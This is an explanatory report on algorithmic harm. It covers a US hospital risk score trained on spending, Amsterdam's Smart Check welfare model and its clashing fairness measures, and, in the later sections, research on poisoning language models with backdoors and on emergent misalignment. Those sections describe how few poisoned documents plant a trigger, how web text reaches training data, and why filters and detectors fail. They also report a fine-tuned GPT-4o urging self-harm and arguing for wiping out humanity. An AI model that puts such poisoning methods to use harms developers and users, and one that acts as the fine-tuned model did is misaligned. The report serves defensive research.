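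A training program like this one contains a line such as `label = total_cost_next_year`. Changing that line changes both the objective and the column of data the model learns from, so both descriptions fit the same edit. A code reviewer could have read the line in a second. But if the written specification was to predict cost, the line was correct, and the reviewer could not have learned from the code that equally ill patients cost different amounts.

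The choice of label is best seen as a design decision that someone needs data to judge. The manager who decides what the program is for should also decide what the score predicts. But to see what effect a label will have, someone has to review the data and compare spending with illness in each group. Fixing the label also takes data work, because people who understand the medicine have to find and combine the right records to make a health label, while insurers already have the costs added up.

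Behavioral testing could have found the fault without access to the code or the training data, but only if the scores were compared with a measure of illness. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), an initial evaluation compared them with costs and suggested that the score was well calibrated across racial groups. Testing South's loan model on decisions by South's officers has the same flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

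Researchers are now trying to make that comparison routine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adapts an idea from psychological testing, where a measure of one trait should be distinguishable from measures of other traits. It proposes a test for whether a model predicts the quantity its developers intended, and warns that a model can satisfy fairness criteria between groups while predicting the wrong thing. A supposed score of medical need that followed spending more closely than illness would be an obvious candidate for this test, though someone would still have to name the rival quantity and collect data on it.

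### What US rules now require of hospitals

A hospital that relied on the score could arguably have violated federal civil rights regulations, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that no regulator had a rule the score had broken. In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred organizations that received HHS funding from using criteria with a racially discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. HHS removed those provisions on July 24, 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Title VI still covers intentional discrimination, but intent would be very hard to show for a model whose developers had excluded race.

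A 2024 HHS rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools." Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination* lists risk prediction and allocation of resources among their uses. Hospitals and insurers had until May 1, 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure traits such as race, sex or age. They must comply whether or not the developer is also liable, as McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains. The cost score used age and sex, so it would have been on a hospital's list, but checking its inputs for race would have found nothing.

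HHS (2026) says the rule's core protections remain in effect after a court ruling against its gender identity provisions, but it is unclear how vigorously the department will enforce them. Even before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that HHS had taken down several online compliance resources and that the department's intentions had become less clear.

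Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified health record software that includes such a tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, such as its intended use, its training data and how its developers validated it. The HHS office responsible for health technology decided in October 2026 to drop this requirement from December 28. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Many of these tools, however, fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Most public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the actual readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Those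 staff could have learned from an accurate entry that the cost score was trained on spending and validated against it.

Buyers can still demand the same facts in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) provides model clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, with a simpler approach for small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients. Runquist also warns that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect a difference of one chronic condition because their hospital had more than 6,000 Black patients. A small clinic may have too few patients from a given group to distinguish such a difference from chance, even if the seller discloses exactly what the score predicts.

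## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam designed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city's welfare department looked for bias before launching it, whereas US hospitals were already using the risk score widely when researchers found its bias. The department found some bias, corrected it, and then found bias in the opposite direction.

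Amsterdam began work on its model in 2019, the year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city consulted outside experts, tested for bias, and gave journalists its code and several versions of the model.

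Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The officials could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier figures, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

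### A readable model trained on past investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators. They may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

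The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature of an application and adds them up. An official can see how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can act as proxies for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

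To find out whether the model was biased, someone had to compare its results with applicants' nationalities. An auditor could read the model and see how the number of addresses affected the score, but not whether immigrants tend to have more addresses.

The training data were 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. Officials had chosen whom to investigate, so the data left out people nobody had suspected. Officials also supplied the labels, and the city admitted that their criteria were open to interpretation. If they treated the same mistake as serious in one group and trivial in another, the model could learn to do the same, just as South's loan model learned its officers' strictness. The hospital score's cost labels, by contrast, were accurate but measured the wrong thing.

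More than 50% of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A data reviewer could have spotted this problem.

### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published results for this version that can be assessed with four different measures of fairness. In the table, "innocent" means human reviewers saw no need for an investigation.

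| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share are innocent? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group is innocent but flagged? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of the innocent, what share does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |

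Which group was worse off depends on the measure. An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so someone who looked only at the false discovery rate would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch.

The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that the harm was in investigating people without cause, and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

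The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite bias, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The published percentages also imply each group's base rate, which is the share of people labelled "investigation worthy". The model wrongly flagged 17.68 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, or 43.88% of those without the label. About 40 of every 100 (17.68 ÷ 0.4388) were therefore without the label, so the base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation (13.70 ÷ 0.2586) gives about 53 without the label and a base rate of about 47%.

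Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how a difference in base rates makes some fairness measures conflict. The paper examines COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than White ones to have been rated high risk. The company that made it replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the base rates in the data were 51% and 39%. With p for the base rate, the quantities are related as follows:

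false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (false discovery rate)/(1 − false discovery rate) × (1 − miss rate)

The miss rate is the share of people with the "investigation worthy" label whom the model fails to flag. For Smart Check, p/(1 − p) was about 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. Suppose a new version had the same false discovery rate of one third in both groups, and missed half the relevant cases in each. Its false positive rates would be:

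- Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 37%
- Dutch: 0.89 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22%

To bring these together, the developers would have to let one of the other two measures differ between the groups.

Amsterdam's chosen measure has the same difficulty, since even a model that met it perfectly would have put innocent non-Dutch applicants at greater risk. If the model wrongly flagged 15 out of every 100 people in each group, the city would have called it fair. But the 15 non-Dutch people would come from 40 who were innocent, and the 15 Dutch people from 53, so the false positive rate would be about 37% for non-Dutch people and 28% for Dutch people.

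The equation rules out complete equality unless the base rates match or the model makes no mistakes, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The equation also does not determine which measure to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check fell between the two because the second look could include a home visit from an official.

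The base rates are also questionable because they are based on officials' labels. If officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their bias produced some of the difference between 60% and 47%, and some of the apparent need for a trade-off.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others and leaves the labels alone. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

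weight = (share of examples expected if group and label were unrelated) ÷ (actual share of examples)

Suppose there are 200 past cases, half of them Western and half non-Western. Officials labeled 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones as worth investigating. If group and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 50 cases, or 25% of the total. Non-Western cases labeled as worth investigating make up 30%, so each of those cases gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83.

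| Group and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, the training data no longer has an overall link between nationality and label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's public Algorithm Register page for *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

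Other gaps widened. Lighthouse Reports found a substantially larger difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Innocent full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than other innocent people, and this difference grew too. The city hadn't noticed this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children.

Ionescu and colleagues studied these side effects in simulated medical data, where they knew every label was correct. When a minority group really had a higher rate of illness, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the model doing worse on the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a tester who looked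 only at accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

The same question about the labels arises in Amsterdam, although the harm is different because people the model misses are spared an investigation. If the labels were accurate, reweighting made the model miss real errors by non-Western applicants and flag Western applicants without cause. If officials had judged non-Western applicants more harshly, reweighting corrected some of that bias. A code reviewer could confirm that the program applied the weights correctly, but to check the labels, someone would have had to judge a sample of the old files again without knowing the applicants' nationalities.

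### The bias reverses

The city piloted the reweighted model on live applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but starting in April according to the city's own accounts. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. An employee checked each flag before any full investigation, and another made the final decision on benefits.

This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations went up, while flagged applications were about as likely to deserve one as under the caseworkers.

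The account on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and it describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker screening decisions on the same applications to compare it with.

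### What could have gone wrong

The cutoff of 0.56 probably explains why the model flagged so many people. It had learned from cases of which about half were worth investigating, and then met a population in which far fewer were. Suppose the true figure was 7%, the share that caseworkers used to flag, and that the scores had been accurate probabilities for the training cases. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 when half of all cases are worth investigating. When only 7% are, the odds become:

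56/44 × 7/93 ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94 to flag only people with a real probability above 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cutoff was too low, because wrong flags greatly outnumbered missed cases compared with earlier tests. It considers this easy to fix.

A low cutoff explains the reversal less easily, because it wrongly flags more people in every group. It could still hurt one group more if many of its members scored just above 0.56. Officials could check this by applying a higher cutoff to the pilot scores and comparing the groups again.

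Distribution shift could explain the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The team had chosen weights to cancel a link between nationality and label among people whom officials had chosen to investigate. If that link was weaker among ordinary applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and shift errors toward Dutch applicants. But the results for men and women also reversed, even though the team had not corrected for gender. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because reweighting by nationality can also affect results by gender through features related to both.

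Another possibility is that the people checking the flags applied uneven standards. The pilot's mistakes fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' mistakes had. If staff cleared these applicants more readily than others with similar paperwork, an even-handed model would have seemed biased against them. The city could have tested for this by having two employees independently judge the same files with names and nationalities removed.

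The difference may also be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. That would be 120 men, and a rate 22% higher would be 146 women. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Chance would be a more plausible explanation if there were fewer wrong flags, and a poor one if there were many more.

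There is therefore fairly good evidence that the cutoff caused the excess investigations, but not enough to distinguish between shift, uneven judgments and chance as causes of the reversed bias. A larger pilot would have reduced the role of chance. Investigating a random sample of applications, whatever their scores, would have shown how common errors were in each group and how many the model missed.

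### Whether the city should have built it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The team could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and he later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

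Some critics had opposed the project regardless of what the tests found. The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the developers to drop age and other variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. The council said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

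Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that balancing the results for migrant women could leave those in certain neighborhoods worse off. Each split makes the groups smaller, so testers are less likely to detect a difference. De Zwart also objected to judging people by what others with similar records had done, and to using AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants. Amnesty International (2023) argues more generally that developing such systems without bias or discrimination is almost impossible in practice.

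Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, gave the strongest reply to the critics when he told the journalists that stopping was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whose process the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. But the critics had not defended the caseworkers, and Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

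Better data could help settle the factual part of these disagreements, such as whether a year of testing could have produced a model less biased than the caseworkers. But the Participation Council's objection about proportionality would remain even if every group had identical error rates.

### After the pilot

On April 17, 2024, the city council accepted the decision to stop. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to that fall. In a 2024 draft letter about preventing bias in handling welfare claims, Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, pointed to staff training and a rule that a second person checks every decision. A second check catches individual mistakes, but two officials with the same prejudice may agree. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer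 Center.

Other Dutch cities still use algorithms to look for rule-breaking. A review by Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that de Zwart once led, found that this was the most common purpose of algorithms used by Dutch municipalities. Many were fairly simple sets of rules derived from legislation, which a reviewer can compare with the law line by line. The group also found that municipalities regularly lacked a legal basis for using an algorithm.

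The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, whether fairness measures can show or prevent discrimination. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that Weerts concluded they cannot do so on their own. These measures can show a difference between groups, but not whether the difference is justified or which groups to compare. Weerts also criticized adding a fairness target to a model without asking why the groups differ, because a developer can meet the target in countless ways unrelated to the reason for setting it. Nearly thirty Dutch organizations, including government bodies and campaign groups, have written a non-binding joint guideline on using fairness methods in profiling.

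De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam has moved slightly in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify requests for municipal tax relief that qualify. An employee makes the final decision, and people still have to apply first.

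## How 250 documents planted a backdoor in language models

Nobody intended the hospital score or Smart Check to go wrong. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns something harmful. The result is often a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoor in South's loan model might make it approve anyone who wrote a certain phrase on the form, while treating other applicants as before.

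Language models are vulnerable to data poisoning because developers pretrain them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model is more than anyone could plausibly supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came mainly from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research center). In their experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested.

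### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore learned from 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which made 12 combinations of model size and number of poisoned documents. The researchers also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, for another 12 combinations. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, giving 72 models.

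The planted behavior was harmless. On meeting a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise it was supposed to write normally. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token in the output. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. The text was already noticeably worse when perplexity rose by 50.

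No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 documents, but models of every size did from 250 or 500. By the end of training, the trigger raised these models' perplexity by more than 200.

### Why the count mattered more than the share

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. For the largest model, that is a tiny share of the training text:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

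Earlier experiments had let the attacker control as much as 0.1% of the text. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
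| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, so larger models were not harder to poison. In the smallest model's training text, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0014% of the total and failed to plant the backdoor. In the largest model's, 250 documents made up about a ninth of that share and succeeded. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference, and the backdoor still began to work after a model had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

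Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it probably does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behavior, switching from English to German, in Pythia, an existing open model. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to keep refusing them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples this took changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

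The rule has at least one exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favor a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, whether or not a trigger was present. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered here. Clean examples may compete more directly with a general preference than with a response to a rare phrase.

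### What the experiment left open

The study's backdoor is far from a successful attack on a commercial chatbot. Gibberish does little damage, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behavior such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion weights, and it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in them. The main experiment also measured the backdoor before any of the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

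A little evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that a backdoor will fail if it has too few examples. The developers of Apertus, a family of openly released models, planted 50 conversations with a harmless backdoor in their pretraining text and repeated them twice. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, could not get the released models to respond to the trigger reliably. They suspect there were too few examples, which would fit the failure of 100 documents in the earlier study.

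Publishing such results could encourage attackers. Souly and colleagues argue that publishing helps defenders more, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Anthropic adds that knowing the exact number of documents is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting their text into the training data at all. These arguments depend on whether defenders can find the poison and how hard it is to get text into the training data, and researchers have since studied both.

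### Whether web text reaches the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that visitors add to other people's web pages would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

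0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first is the chance that a page lets visitors add text. The second is the chance that this text survives when software strips out menus and other clutter. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters for language and quality. To get 250 passages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation.

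A real attack could well be harder. The simulated passages averaged 37.5 words, far less than the 1,680 tokens of a poisoned document in the earlier study, so 250 of them might not plant the same backdoor. Some sites have protections against bots that the simulation could not detect, and developers use different crawlers and filters. The same method also ruled out online advertising as a route, because the archived pages don't include the text of the ads.

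Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but left about two thirds of the planted claims intact. Rewriting might therefore stop the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted but miss poison that reads like normal prose.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, though the speed varied between runs. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on clean data has had mixed results as a defense.

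Graf and colleagues pretrained models to prefer one company over its rival, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the planted preference, but one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that makes a software agent run an attacker's command. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then applied clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In their largest model, with 4 billion weights, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a second type of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%, and it was 1.4% in a single run with the poison reduced to 2,500 documents.

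Those 2,500 documents contained roughly as much text as the 250 in the earlier study, yet they produced only a weak version of the dangerous behavior. The earlier result is therefore a poor guide to how many documents other backdoors require. Model size may have different effects because clean training data contains plenty of ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general preference, but is unlikely to include an example that contradicts the response to a trigger.

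Later training can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior so weakly that it appeared in at most 0.2% of responses. After reinforcement learning on clean data, it appeared in 40% to 98% of responses to the kinds of prompts the models had trained on. The planted behavior led to correct answers, which the training rewarded. An even weaker version did not become more common. Someone who tested these models only before the reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the problem, so developers need to test again after every stage of training.

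### Overall quality as a warning sign

Developers routinely measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and it would be convenient if poisoned models scored worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this score declines as the poisoned share of the data, ε, increases. They compared the perplexity of a poisoned model on clean text with that of a clean model trained the same way:

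Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

In the experiments, the exponent a was not a whole number, which is surprising. Training moves the weights toward the point where the loss is lowest, and a small amount of poisoned data shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε. If the loss curve is smooth, it is almost flat at the bottom, so this shift raises the loss in proportion to ε², and a should be 2.

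Halder and colleagues' explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data. If training limits the influence of extreme examples, it keeps out some poison but also loses some of what the rare clean examples teach. The best compromise depends on ε, which breaks the simple rule. In a simplified model that they can solve exactly, there are two answers:

- a = q/(q + 2) if the number of dimensions in the model grows in proportion to the data
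- a = 2 − 2/q if there is far more data than that

A higher q means extreme examples are rarer. With q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so removing 90% of the poison would reduce the damage about 5-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. For real language models, the explanation is still a hypothesis, and the measured exponent changes with model size and training time.

This theory predicts general decline, not whether a backdoor works. If a developer doubles the clean text while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, the poisoned share falls by about half, so the formula predicts less damage to overall quality. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, however, the backdoor worked about as well with more clean text. Good performance on ordinary text is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard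 tests after pretraining, and the matching clean model scored 58.3%.

### Looking for poison in the data

Reading the training code would not reveal the backdoor, because the same code produces both poisoned and clean models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which they are not designed to find.

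Reviewing the data seems more promising than reviewing the code, since the poisoned documents are in the training data and can be read. But a random sample would almost certainly miss all 250, and a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter removed 90%, the remaining 250 would still be enough for the gibberish backdoor.

Filters can also fail even when defenders know what they are looking for. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning their poisoned datasets, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model checked the examples after receiving a full description of the attack and its target, and in another, a model rewrote every answer. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell clean examples from four kinds of poisoned ones, and it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some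 of these defenses stopped more conventional attacks, so they are still worth using.

Checking a document's source may be easier than checking its content. Graf and colleagues suggest treating visitors' contributions separately from the rest of a web page, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to see what has been added. They have not measured how much poisoned text these checks would catch.

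### Looking for a backdoor in the model

Behavioral testing has an obvious difficulty, which is that the tester doesn't know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover it from the model. Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text under 510 different settings and collects phrases that keep recurring. It then adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

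- The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes less varied.
- Its output is very different from what it writes without the phrase.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both before and after its researchers planted backdoors in them. The company reports that the scanner is effective and seldom flags a clean model.

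The scanner needs access to the weights, so customers can't use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a set phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor, so a scanner of this kind would have very little evidence to analyze.

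*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights, without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of the 16 tests where the attacker had adapted to the method. A defense's success rate against attackers who don't know about it can therefore be badly misleading.

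Another option is to watch for the trigger while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that, on a model with 8 billion weights, its monitor ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one 98.7% to 99.2% of the time. This is impressive, but triggers may be very rare. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. General-purpose monitors do much worse. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, an AI auditor flagged 22 responses, but only one contained the planted behavior.

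Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a set of English-French models in which the developers had planted harmless backdoors that made them switch languages. Some signals inside the models identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning those signals off rarely stopped the language switching. Turning off certain other signals reduced the switching by up to 79 percentage points. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, which a real defender usually would not.

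For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue the attacker's command for the attack to succeed. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky steps. These precautions offer little protection against a backdoor in a chatbot, where the harm is in the text itself.

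## Harmful traits learned from data that looked harmless or narrow

Each of the 250 poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so a reviewer who opened one would have seen that something was wrong. Reviewing the data would have helped less in two other experiments. One used programming examples with visible faults, but a reviewer who spotted every fault would still have badly underestimated the effect of training on them. The other used lists of numbers, and reading them revealed nothing.

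### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges about programming. Each paired a request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with an answer containing a security flaw, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas.

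The Decoder reports that Owain Evans, one of the researchers, put the rate at about 20% of answers to neutral, open-ended questions. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The effect was small when training used 500 different examples instead of 6,000. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

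Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. First they kept the requests and replaced the answers with secure code, and the model stayed harmless. Then they kept the insecure answers and rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model trained on this data showed no misalignment either.

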